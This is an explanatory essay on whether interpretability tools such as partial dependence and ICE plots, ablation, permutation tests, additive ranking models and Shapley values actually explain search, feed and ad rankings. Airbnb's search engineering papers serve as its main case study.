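# Explanation tools in search, feed and ad ranking, and whether they restore understanding

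## How a ranking decision is made, and what it would mean to explain it

A ranking system orders items, such as search results, posts in a feed or advertisements, for one person at one moment. Early systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Most large ones now use ranking models, programs that learn from records of what people clicked, watched or bought and give each candidate item a score. The model's inputs are called features, and might include the price of a holiday flat, the age of a post or the number of times someone has visited an author's profile. Training, rather than an engineer, sets how much each feature counts, by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers until the model's predictions fit the records.

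An engineer can therefore inspect every number in the model and still be unable to say why one post came third. Companies and researchers have built tools to recover the reasons afterwards. These include reports for engineers on which features matter most, written reasons for staff who work from a ranked list, and "Why am I seeing this?" notices for users. Whether these tools restore understanding depends on how a ranking is made and on what we count as understanding.

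### One post on its way to the screen

Explore, Instagram's page of recommended photos and videos, is unusually well documented. Instagram's owner, Meta, described Explore's stages in an engineering post (Meta, 2023), and its public description *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives more recent numbers. Suppose a user who likes baking opens the page, and one of Instagram's billions of posts is a short video of someone shaping a loaf.

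The system first has to retrieve the video. Scoring every post with the best model would take far too long, so several faster methods each fetch some candidates. Some are simple rules, such as taking whatever is trending. Another is the "two-tower" model, a pair of neural networks, one given only facts about the user and the other only facts about the post. Each network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. Training moves users close to the posts they engage with, and the system picks posts near the user. Meta can compute the posts' positions in advance because they do not depend on the user. But the model cannot use features that combine the user and the post, which Meta describes as usually the most powerful ones. At most 1,500 posts get through, and later stages cannot add the loaf video if it is not among them.

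A second two-tower model then cuts the field to 100. Meta trains it to guess which posts the next, heavier model would place at the top, so it is a cheap imitation of that model. The heavier model reads the joint features too, and for each post it predicts the probability of several actions, such as a click, a like or a request to see less. A formula combines the predictions:

Value = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

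Each W is a weight that Meta chooses. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 20, a loaf video with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01 scores 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.60. A football clip with probabilities of 0.50, 0.04 and 0.01 scores 0.50. If Meta lowers the weight on likes from 5 to 1, the loaf video falls to 0.20 and the football clip, at 0.34, ranks above it. The predictions about the user have not changed, so a tool that examined only the prediction model would not detect the change. These weights are among the "literally hundreds" of tunable parameters that Meta describes.

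The system applies re-ordering rules last. It may remove or demote posts that look harmful, and it may separate two posts by the same author. The loaf video can have the highest value of the remaining candidates and still move down because the same baker made the post above it.

Some companies are now merging these stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a single Transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that does retrieval and both rounds of ranking, and reports a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold. The three stages keep some computation of their own, but they share part of the network and train together, so it should become harder to trace a bad result to one of them.

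With ads, the advertiser first chooses an audience, for instance by age, location or interests (targeting), and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad (delivery). Instagram describes an auction in which the highest "total value" wins, calculated from the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and a score for the ad's quality. Meta's *Bidding overview* calls the combination of bid and probability the "effective bid". If quality is ignored and the bid is simply multiplied by the probability, a flour company's $20 bid for a purchase with a 1% probability is worth 20 cents. It loses to a game company's $4 bid for an installation with an 8% probability, which is worth 32 cents. Google also tells advertisers that a rival with a higher bid can lose, and its auction takes account of the search terms and the searcher's location.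 So a true statement about an ad's target audience can leave out most of the reason a particular person saw it.

### A formula, some trees and a network

The kind of model that does the scoring strongly affects how much of the reason for a ranking people can recover. For example, a search might return two holiday flats. Flat A costs $120 a night and has a rating of 4.6 and 30 past bookings. Flat B costs $90 a night and has a rating of 4.2 and 10 past bookings.

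Suppose first that an engineer wrote the scoring formula by hand: 10 × rating − 0.1 × price + 0.2 × bookings. A scores 46 − 12 + 6 = 40 and B scores 42 − 9 + 2 = 35. Anyone who has the formula can see that A ranks first because it gains 4 points over B on rating and 4 on bookings and loses 3 on price. B's host can also work out that cutting the price by more than $50 would put B first.

Instead of using the formula, the system could add the outputs of two small decision trees. The first tree branches at a price of $100. Below that, a flat gets 0.8 if its rating is above 4.5 and 0.3 otherwise; at $100 or more, it gets 0.5 if it has over 20 bookings and 0.1 otherwise. The second tree gives 0.4 for a rating above 4.5 and 0.1 otherwise. A scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. One can still trace both paths, but the advice to B's host is different. Cutting the price to $40 would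 no longer change B's score, while a rating of 4.6 would raise it to 1.2 and put B first. Working systems add up hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each path is still readable, but the sum is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Engineers then use aids such as the partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's average output changes as one feature varies.

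The third kind is a neural network. Airbnb used all three kinds in turn for its search and eventually settled on a network. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) gives its typical dimensions as 195 inputs, a layer of 127 units and a layer of 83. That comes to about 35,000 weights, which is small by present standards. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a unit has two inputs, one equal to 1 when a flat is cheap and the other equal to 1 when it has good reviews, and the unit adds them and subtracts 1. For a flat that is both cheap and well reviewed, the output is 1, and removing either input reduces it to 0. Each input therefore seems to account for the whole output, and the two credits add up to 2. Any division of the credit between them is a convention.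 Shapley values, a popular one, average over every order of adding the features. A network with thousands of inputs has this problem many times over, across successive layers, and some of its inputs may be embeddings, whose individual numbers have no meaning that can be put into words.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a very long formula or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) lists boosted trees, deep neural networks and Transformers as the common designs for the scoring stage, but none of these is small in commercial use.

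### Faithful and plausible explanations

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to understand one decision or the whole model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses "global" for an understanding of the entire trained model and "local" for an understanding of its result on one input and on small deviations from that input. Feature importance, which measures how much a model relies on a feature over many decisions, is global, while an attribution, which divides one output among the features that went into it, is local. Neither can replace the other. For example, a feature that records an unresolved safety complaint might affect one search in ten thousand and appear near the bottom of an importance report, but still be the only reason one host's flat dropped off the first page.

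An item's position in a ranking also depends on the scores of the other items. Flat B can fall from second to fifth with its score unchanged because three higher-scoring flats came onto the market, and an attribution of B's score would not show the reason for the drop.

The more important distinction is between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard statement of this distinction for models that process language. They credit it to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Herman, and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on a predicted risk of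 reoffending and wrongly believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

They also argue that nobody can establish faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because a person who could tell would already understand the model. Showing that users do better with an explanation does not establish it either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, although every highlight was false. Better evidence comes from intervening on the model, for instance by deleting the supposedly important inputs and checking whether the output changes. In a feed, one could test a stock reason such as "you follow this account" by removing the follow and seeing whether the post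 moves. These interventions still rest on assumptions about how inputs combine, as the example of the unit with two inputs showed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Three tests of understanding

Explanations serve several purposes at once. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), drawing on research into how people explain things to one another, lists among them learning to make better predictions, assigning blame to a component, and justifying or persuading. An observer would notice if an explanation failed at either of the first two. Persuasion is a poor standard because it succeeds as soon as the listener is satisfied. A stricter standard is whether the explanation lets someone predict what the ranking will do, find the cause of a fault, or change the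 outcome on purpose.

Researchers have studied prediction the most, under the name "simulatability". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the most careful early experiment. They showed students examples of a model's inputs and outputs, asked them to predict its output on new cases, then repeated the test after adding explanations to the examples. In a second version, the students had to predict what the model would do after an edit to the input. The experiment covered 32 students, five explanation methods and two tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, and whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. A method that pointed to similar known cases raised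 accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. Nothing else had a clear effect, and the students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them.

This is weaker support for explanation tools than the 11 points suggest. Two of the twenty comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so the study could easily have missed modest benefits. The students also chose between only two answers, while a ranking has a great many possible outcomes. Even successful prediction would show only that an explanation is useful, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes from being faithful.

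Someone can find a fault in a model without being able to predict much of what it will do. An engineer who notices that a ranking model ignores reviews has found something worth investigating, even if she could not guess the order of results for any particular search. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models let the team correct errors in the data and abandon false assumptions, which led to significant improvement.

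An explanation that shows people how to change an outcome can also help them game the system. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores, where the published factors allow people to improve their score by asking for higher credit limits, with no change in their ability to repay. Platforms have the same reason to be vague with sellers and creators. However, Lipton's reading of European rules implies that, to be useful to the person affected by a decision, an explanation must make claims that could be shown to be false and offer a way to contest them.

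Different people need these abilities to different degrees. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes users, who want to check that a recommendation fits their preferences, from developers, who have to locate faults, and regulators, who check compliance. An engineer mostly needs to find faults and change the system. Engineers who can't predict a change's effect well can run an A/B test, which serves two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Other employees, such as a salesperson with a ranked list of customers to call, cannot alter the model but need to predict it well enough to know when to overrule it. A user needs a control that works more than a full account of the model. An outside auditor has the hardest position, because an auditor must predict behaviour across a whole population and trace harms to a cause,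 often from the company's own explanations, and so depends most on those explanations being faithful.

### Working insight or acceptable stories

Defenders of explanation tools can argue that the tools are useful without being exact. Lipton notes that explanations given after the fact can convey useful information without revealing the mechanism, as people's accounts of their own decisions do. Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model or range of inputs. Leaving out detail can also help the reader. Meta found that too much technical detail can obscure a system, and chose to present only the ten most important prediction models in its public descriptions. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it leads an engineer to a broken feature.

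Rudin, by contrast, argues that an explanation that matched a black-box model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can misstate how the model produced them. A second model could reproduce a risk score by using race where the original used age and criminal record, and would then be wrong about the factors people cared about. She would call such explanations summaries of predictions, and she warns that they leave engineers with two models to troubleshoot. She recommends building models that people can read from the start. Her argument is about high-stakes decisions, and her claim that simple models perform about as well is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. A feed that ranks video for hundreds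 of millions of people doesn't fit those conditions well.

Much of the disagreement over approximate explanations is about which cases they get wrong. If the errors are random, an engineer can learn a lot from an explanation by checking a few dozen cases. But if the errors fall on unusual items, the explanation fails in the cases that make people ask for one, such as a good listing ranked on page nine or an ad that seems to be based on private information. The average rate of agreement with the model can be the same either way, so somebody has to test the explanation against the model on the disputed items. Hardly anyone outside the company has the access to do that.

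## Airbnb's engineers try to read their own search model

Unlike outsiders, Airbnb's search engineers had built the ranking model, could run it on any input and could test changes on live traffic. In a series of papers from 2018 onwards, they describe how they tried to work out what the model was doing, and they are unusually frank about the attempts that failed.

The team acknowledged that its search model became harder to interpret when it replaced decision trees with a neural network. With the trees, Haldar and colleagues had relied on an in-house tool for partial dependence plots. To draw one for price, an engineer sets the price of every listing in a sample to $50 and averages the model's scores, then repeats this at $60, $70 and so on. On the neural network, the tool only caused confusion. This mattered in practice because estimates of feature importance had helped the engineers decide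 where to spend their time.

Before showing a model to guests, Airbnb's engineers tested it on logged searches using a measure called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). A search scores 1 if the model puts the listing that the guest booked in first place, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth, and the model's NDCG is the average over many searches.

### Four attempts on one network

The engineers first tried to split the network's final score into a contribution from each input. They soon saw a conceptual error in this idea: they had no clean way to separate one input's influence after it had passed through a unit. A unit passes on zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so the effect of one input depends on all the others. An input that adds 1 to the sum has no effect on the score if it raises the sum from −2 to −1, but has its full effect if it raises the sum from 0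 to 1.

They then tried ablation, which means removing one feature, retraining the model and measuring how far NDCG falls. The drops looked like the noise they saw whenever they retrained a model. Haldar, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb*, later measured this noise on newer models by training each design eight times and changing only the random seed. NDCG ranged from 0.6772 to 0.6781 for the simplest design and from 0.6824 to 0.6879 for the most variable one. A single feature needs a fairly large effect to stand out from that noise. The 2018 team also suspected that its features overlapped so much that the network could make up for any missing one from the rest. They compared the problem to the ship of Theseus, because if engineers can remove each feature in turn without a significant loss, it might seem that they can remove them all.

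Ablation worked much better on a whole group of features. In *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020) investigated why NDCG was 6% lower for newly created listings than for established ones. They removed every feature that records how past guests behaved, such as the number of earlier bookings, and NDCG fell by 4.5%. The network relied heavily on information that new listings do not have, so the team built a component that estimates these features for a new listing from nearby listings of the same capacity. In a live test, bookings of new listings rose by 14% and bookings overall by 0.38%. This is the clearest case in the Airbnb papers of an importance measurement leading to a fix.

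The third attempt in 2018 was a permutation test. The engineers shuffled one feature's values among the listings in a test set and measured how much the trained network's ranking got worse. Unlike ablation, which requires training a new model without the feature, this measures how much the existing model uses the feature, so it avoids the noise of retraining. But the engineers called the results "somewhat nonsensical". The number of rooms came out as one of the most important features. It is correlated with price, amenities and party size, so shuffling it alone produces listings that do not exist, such as an eight-room studio for two at $60 a night. Nothing like them had appeared in training, so the network's errors on them revealed little about how it used the number of rooms in real searches. Correlated features also cause problems for Shapley attributions. The team still used the test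 to find candidates for removal, because if shuffling a feature made no difference at all, the model probably did not depend on it.

The last tool, TopBot (short for "top-bottom analyzer"), ranked the listings for each search in a test set without altering the data, then compared the features of the top listings with those of the bottom ones. Prices skewed lower at the top, which the team took as a sign that the model was sensitive to price. The distributions of review counts looked much the same at both ends, which gave the engineers something to investigate because they had expected reviews to matter.

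TopBot avoids impossible listings, but it describes only the results of the ranking. If a model ignored price and favoured small flats, TopBot would still show low prices at the top, because small flats are usually cheaper. Rudin would call this a summary of predictions. An engineer can use it to spot a surprising pattern but needs another method to find the cause.

Some of the most concrete fixes in the 2018 paper came from examining the inputs alone, which didn't require understanding the network. The engineers plotted the distribution of each feature and looked for spikes. They found prices logged in the wrong currency for some regions, and monthly prices logged as daily ones for stays of more than 28 days. An odd distribution for occupancy, the share of a listing's future dates already taken, led them to discover that the model had no information about length of stay. Some hosts required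 minimum stays of months, which filled their calendars at a different rate.

### Whether the network preferred cheaper flats

The 2020 paper describes several rounds of experiments on a single question. The team had noticed that each successful new model also lowered the average price of the search results, and it suspected that prices were still too high for guests. To check, the engineers compared the price of each booked listing with the median price of the results that the guest had seen. They expected the differences to spread evenly around zero, but guests tended to book below the median. Most guests should prefer the cheaper of two otherwise equal flats, and the team was not sure that its model ranked them that way.

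With no reliable way to read the network, the engineers rebuilt it so that they could read its treatment of price. They removed price from the inputs and gave it a term of its own:

score = DNN(guest, query, listing without price) − tanh(w × P + b)

DNN stands for the neural network. P is the logarithm of (1 + price) ÷ (1 + median price), so it is zero for a listing at the median. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the trained values of w and b are 0.33 and −0.9. The price term therefore adds about 0.72 to the score of a listing at the median price, 0.59 at twice the median and 0.81 at half of it. Doubling the price from the median lowers a listing's score by 0.13, regardless of its other features. The model was trained on pairs of booked and unbooked listings, so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their booking chances, and a drop of 0.13 means about 12% fewer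 expected bookings.

An engineer could now answer the question about price with a formula. In the A/B test, the average price of search results fell by 5.7%, as the team had predicted, but bookings fell by 1.5%. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (Haldar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gain of 1.9% as one of the company's largest improvements in several years. The team attributed the fall in bookings to interactions between price and other features. $300 may be a bargain for six people in August and far too much for one person in February, but the separate price term penalises both equally. NDCG had dropped on the training data as well as the test data, which suggests that the model had become too simple to fit the patterns in the bookings.

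The next design let price interact with other features while guaranteeing that a higher price could never raise a score. The engineers fed the network −P, which falls as price rises. They squared every weight on the paths from price to the score, so that a weight of −3 acted as 9 and no weight could reverse the effect of price. The other features also had a separate part of the network with no such constraint. Bookings fell by 1.6%. The engineers concluded that requiring a higher price to lower the score in every circumstance was too strict.

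They then replaced the rule with a softer preference for low prices. Each training example was a pair of listings, one booked and one not, and they added a second label saying which was cheaper. The model was now trained to reduce a weighted mix of two errors, misjudging the booking and ranking the more expensive listing higher. The engineers set the weights to favour low prices as strongly as possible without reducing NDCG on logged searches. In the live test, prices fell by 3.3% and bookings by 0.67%. The offline check had missed the loss in bookings because it only reordered the top results already in the logs, whereas on the live site the new model scored the entire inventory, including listings that had never ranked near the first page.

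### One search at a time

Guests booked below the median price, yet each attempt to lower prices had reduced bookings. The engineers went back to the old network to see how it used price. Its partial dependence plots were gently sloping straight lines, which suggested that price had a mild, simple effect and contradicted everything else they knew.

An invented example shows how an average can mislead in this way. Suppose a studio's score drops by one point when its price reaches $80, a one-bedroom flat's at $120 and a family flat's at $160. The average score then falls by a third of a point at each of those prices. With hundreds of flats and as many thresholds, the average becomes a smooth, gentle slope, although no flat's score behaves like that. The averaged plot is informative when a feature has much the same effect on every item, and the engineers said it failed because the effects of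 features in their network depended on one another.

They therefore drew individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show a separate curve for each listing instead of an average. For each listing in one search, they varied the price across the range, held the other features fixed, and plotted the score. The curves sloped downwards, and the team found the same pattern in a collection of randomly chosen searches. The old network already scored a listing lower as its price rose, and the redesigned models had been pushing prices down at the expense of quality.

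Of all the tools in the two papers, ICE did the most to correct a mistaken belief about the model. It also needed only the old network and some logged searches, so the team could have drawn the plots before running three experiments that lost bookings. But like the permutation test, ICE can test the network on unrealistic listings. Sweeping the price of a six-bedroom villa down to $30 creates a listing that no guest has ever seen, so that end of the curve is extrapolation. The plots also can't show whether a downward slope is as steep as it should be.

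The engineers got the idea for a better model from the booking records. When they split the gap between median and booked price by city, it was much larger in less popular cities, often in developing markets, than in the popular cities that supplied most bookings. They guessed that the network had learned a trade-off between price and quality that suited the popular cities and was applying it everywhere. The training setup supported this guess, because the two listings in each training pair always came from the same search. Features of the search, such as the city, were therefore identical for both listings and had little influence on which one the model preferred. Removing those features barely changed NDCG.

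The new model used two networks, like the two-tower models Meta uses to select candidates for Instagram, but Airbnb used them for the ranking itself. One network turned information about the search and the guest into 100 numbers representing the ideal listing for that trip. The other produced 100 numbers for each actual listing. Listings ranked higher the closer their numbers were to the ideal, and training moved booked listings closer and unbooked ones further away. In the A/B test, bookings rose by 0.6% and revenue by 0.75%. Average prices fell by 2.3%, although the model wasn't designed to lower them.

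The team then checked whether the model worked for the reason they had in mind. In new ICE plots, the score no longer always fell as the price rose. For some listings it peaked at a certain price, which fitted the idea of a right price for the trip. Colleagues worried that hosts of poor listings could climb by choosing that price, but the peaks appeared only for high-quality listings that already ranked near the top, which was some reassurance. The engineers also reduced the 100 numbers for each search to a two-dimensional map, where searches with similar party sizes and lengths of stay clustered together. They wrote that none of this was "hard evidence" that the model had learned the right price, but the checks gave them enough confidence to go ahead.

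The same paper also describes a bias in the training data. Guests pay most attention to the top of the page, so a listing placed there collects bookings partly because of its position. Early models had relied heavily on price, which is easier to learn from than quality or location. Cheap listings therefore appeared near the top, and their bookings became training data for the next model. The engineers corrected for this by giving the network each listing's position during training and setting that input to zero for every listing when ranking. Bookings rose by a further 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%. The engineers took the rise in revenue as a sign that successive models had overestimated guests' preference for low prices. If they are right, the ICE plots had correctly described a network that was partly wrong about guests. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a ranking model can't reveal that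 kind of error, because it comes from the records used to train the model.

### Explaining by experiment

In the price work, ICE plots showed the engineers how the old network treated price, and plots of booked prices by city gave them an idea for a better design. Only live A/B tests could show which model led to more bookings, and three times in a row the results went against what the team had hoped. The tests did not explain these results, though. The team attributed the 1.5% loss to price interacting with other features, but this remained a hypothesis.

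Engineers can, however, design an experiment to distinguish between reasons. The Airbnb team did this for its map, which shows search results as price pins. Haldar and colleagues randomly shuffled the top listings on the map, and bookings did not change. The same shuffle had reduced bookings by as much as 8% for searches from the search box. Higher-ranked pins still drew more clicks, which suggested that rank did matter on the map, but the team relied on the experiment. If guests spread their attention evenly over the pins, showing weak pins wastes some of it. The engineers therefore removed any pin whose predicted chance of a booking fell too far below that of the best one. Uncancelled bookings rose by 1.9% in a test with 34 million searchers in each group.

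Some colleagues worried that guests who saw fewer pins thought the area was nearly sold out and booked in a hurry. The team tested this by comparing three versions of the map: one with the usual pins (18 in their example), one with only the best 14 of them, and one with 14 chosen at random from the 18. If urgency had been driving bookings, the map with random pins should have gained as well. Instead its bookings fell by 1.5% against the full map, and the team concluded that urgency played no part. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a larger loss from having fewer flats to choose from could hide a small effect of urgency. But the test does rule out urgency as the main cause, which the team could not have done with any plot of the ranking model.

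Airbnb's engineers also found explanations by analysing the training method. *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) shows algebraically that a model trained on pairs of listings fills every position with the listing that most bookers would prefer. If about 80% of guests lean towards affordable places and 20% towards quality, the entire first page shows what the 80% like. The team changed the method to lower the scores of listings too similar to those already placed, and reported strong gains in live tests. The paper also returns to averaged plots, with one for price over 100,000 listings. Scores are normalised within each search, price is shown as a percentage increase, and the curve falls. This time the team checked the plot against experiments that measured guests' response to price directly, which also showed that bookings drop sharply as prices rise.

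The engineers also looked at pairs of listings and guessed which one a guest had booked. They were right 70% of the time, and the model was right 88% of the time. This suggests that an engineer who finds a ranking strange will often be wrong to think the model has made a mistake, though it does not show how well the engineers could predict the model.

The more recent models are harder to examine with the 2020 tools. Haldar and colleagues explain why with an example of three flats. Two are identical and in the same building, but one costs $10 less, and the third is quite different. Nearly all guests prefer the cheaper twin to the other, yet each twin does about equally well against the third flat. No model that gives each flat a single fixed score can reproduce this, because if the cheaper twin scored far above the other, it would also have a much larger lead over the third flat than the other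 twin has. Since early 2025 Airbnb has therefore used an additional model that scores each of the top listings in light of the others. An engineer can still vary one flat's price, but the other listings' scores now change as well, and the curve may look different in another search. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (2026) lists three main models in the process. The first narrows down tens of thousands of homes, the second scores each remaining home separately, and the third reorders the top results jointly. An ICE plot of the second model would leave out the other two.

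The 2025 team also found that gains in NDCG on logged searches did not translate evenly into bookings, and it lists as an open question why some kinds of NDCG gain matter more than others. It relies on A/B tests for the final judgment on any model.

### Ranking models that people can read

Rudin would ask why Airbnb built a model that took so much work to understand. She defines a readable model broadly, usually as one whose form is constrained, for example by monotonicity, so that it is useful to someone or respects something people know about the subject. By this standard, Airbnb's network whose scores could never rise with price was lightly constrained, and still far from a model in which people can see how all the variables work together.

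Airbnb search also looks like a problem where she expects simple models to do well, since most of its inputs are plain properties such as price, amenities and past bookings. The losses of 1.5% and 1.6% therefore count against her view, but only partly. The team's two ways of making price readable were both stricter than her approach requires. She also objects to judging readable models by a single comparison on a fixed dataset, and cites her team's corrections to the New York grid data as an example of what such a comparison misses. Finally, her argument is about high-stakes decisions, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which argues along similar lines, counts online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which the field essentially developed. The order of holiday flats is probably a low-stakes matter for a guest too, though it may not be for a host who lives off the bookings.

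In *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues at Google (2020) built a ranking model closer to what she has in mind. Each feature has its own small neural network, which turns the feature's value into a partial score, and an item's score is the sum of its partial scores. Because each network takes only one feature as input, an engineer can plot it and see exactly what that feature contributes at every value, without averaging.

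In this design, a feature shared by all the items in a search, such as the user's region, would add the same amount to every score and so not affect the ranking. The Airbnb team had a very similar problem with its search features. Zhuang and colleagues used such features to set the weight of each partial score, so that distance might count for more in some kinds of search than in others. On data from the Chrome Web Store, Google's shop for browser extensions, this raised NDCG for the top five results from 34.94 to 39.88 (here on a scale of 0 to 100).

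The loss of accuracy is clearest on WEB30K, a public Microsoft search dataset with 136 features for each result. Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022) later tested a compromise on the same data in *ILMART*. They built a model from decision trees that each use one feature, then added trees that use two, with at most 50 pairs of features. An engineer can plot a pair as a coloured grid. The table gives NDCG for the top ten results.

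| Model | Zhuang and colleagues | Lucchese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One small network per feature | 45.09 | 45.73 |
| Trees with one feature each | 44.37 | 47.05 |
| The same, plus trees for 46 pairs of features | – | 49.55 |
| Ordinary neural network | 47.31 | – |
| Ordinary network fed the readable partial scores | 48.21 | – |
| Full tree model, unrestricted | – | about 52 |

The two teams ran separate tests and got slightly different figures for the same method, so it is safest to compare figures within a column. In each column, the best readable model trails the best conventional model without readable parts by a little under 5%. Airbnb had seen significant differences in bookings between models whose NDCG differed by only 0.7%, so it would be very unlikely to accept a 5% gap if one carried over to its search. Most of the improvement from pairs came from the first few that Lucchese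 and colleagues added, which suggests that a small number of interactions account for much of what a simple additive model misses. A price curve that varied with location or party size might have recovered some of the bookings that Airbnb lost with its separate price term, but none of the designs in the 2020 paper used one.

Readable curves can still mislead an engineer about which features matter. Zhuang and colleagues compared the height of each feature's curve with how much the ranking worsened when they shuffled that feature, the same kind of test that had given Airbnb an odd answer about rooms. In a model trained to predict each item's relevance grade, tall curves did not reliably belong to important features, because the model had mostly learned to tell apart the many poor results that nobody would see. When they trained the model to get the order right, the two measures agreed better.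 They also replaced each small network with a line of five straight segments, which made the models 17 to 23 times faster. But the lines fitted worst at values that few items have, and Zhuang and colleagues note that some of those items may deserve high scores.

Neither team tested whether people understand these models better. Zhuang and colleagues say there is no agreed way to measure interpretability, and claim only that their model is about as readable as other additive models. An engineer would have 136 curves to look at on WEB30K. Lucchese and colleagues cut the number of features to 79 but added 46 grids, which is still a lot to hold in mind. A full set of exact curves would still be considerably better than TopBot for finding faults. An engineer who expected reviews to matter could look up the curve for reviews and see whether it was flat.

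Airbnb's researchers now use a readable model to study price, but they keep it separate from the ranking system. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a logit model, a standard tool in economics, in which each guest picks the listing they value most. That value depends on the listing's price, its other known qualities and some qualities the researchers can't observe. One number, the price parameter, measures how strongly guests react to a change in price. The researchers combine it with average price and average market share to calculate the percentage of demand a host loses by charging 1% more. The aim is to help hosts set competitive prices. The model predicts how guests are likely to respond to a discount, but not how far the discount will move the listing up the search results.

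## Shapley attributions applied to a ranked list

Airbnb's engineers gave up on splitting a listing's score among its inputs. The most popular way to do this comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a group's earnings among its members when what each one adds depends on who has already joined. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee adapted it into SHAP, a family of methods that treat features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Much of SHAP's appeal is that engineers can apply it to any model they can run, including a neural network.

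### Dividing one score among its features

Imagine giving a model its features one at a time. Each new feature changes the score, and the size of the change depends on which features came before it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every possible order. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula, which in plain notation is:

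φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over the sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in S. The factorials give the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a flat scores x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, where x1 is 1 if the flat has good reviews, x2 is 1 if it is cheap, and both are otherwise 0. A flat with both properties scores 4, and one with neither scores 0, which is the baseline. Adding good reviews first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding the low price then raises it to 4, so reviews get 1 and price gets 3. In the other order, reviews get 3 and price gets 1. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 2 for each property.

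Shapley attribution splits the flat's extra 2 points from the combination equally between the two properties, so good reviews get 2 points of credit in total. But no change to a flat's reviews would change its score by 2 points. Losing its good reviews would lower this flat's score by 3 points, and gaining them would raise the score of a flat with neither property by only 1.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only division that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the difference between the score and the baseline (efficiency). Two features that always make the same difference get the same credit (symmetry), and a feature that never makes any difference gets none (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, a feature's credit in it is the sum of its credits in those two (additivity). This is a strong argument for Shapley values if one accepts the conditions, but Kumar and colleagues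 doubt additivity in particular. It suits models that add up separate effects, but for other models it can produce uninformative attributions. For example, if a score is the product of three independent features that average 0, an item with values of 10, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 1. Each feature gets a third of the credit regardless of its size, because the expected score is 0 until all three values are known.

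The calculation is also slow, because a model with n features has 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, or about 70 trillion for 46 features. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, evaluates only a sample of the sets. For decision trees, a shortcut called TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the proportions of training examples that fell into each leaf.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

A ranking model can't run with gaps in its input, so missing features need substitute values. The example above used zero. SHAP methods usually try values from other cases and average the resulting scores, but they differ in which cases they use. An interventional method draws the missing values from all cases, while a conditional method draws them only from cases that match the known features.

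The interventional and conditional methods can give different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose two teams at a booking site log the same review score as x1 and x2, and the ranking model's output is x1. Review scores average 0, and one flat has a score of 1. Under the interventional method, setting x2 to 1 doesn't affect x1, so the expected output stays at 0. Only x1 changes the output, and the attribution is (1, 0). Under the conditional method, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5).

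If the model were score = x2 instead, every real flat would get the same score, and no guest or A/B test could distinguish the two models. The interventional attribution would change to (0, 1), while the conditional one would remain (0.5, 0.5).

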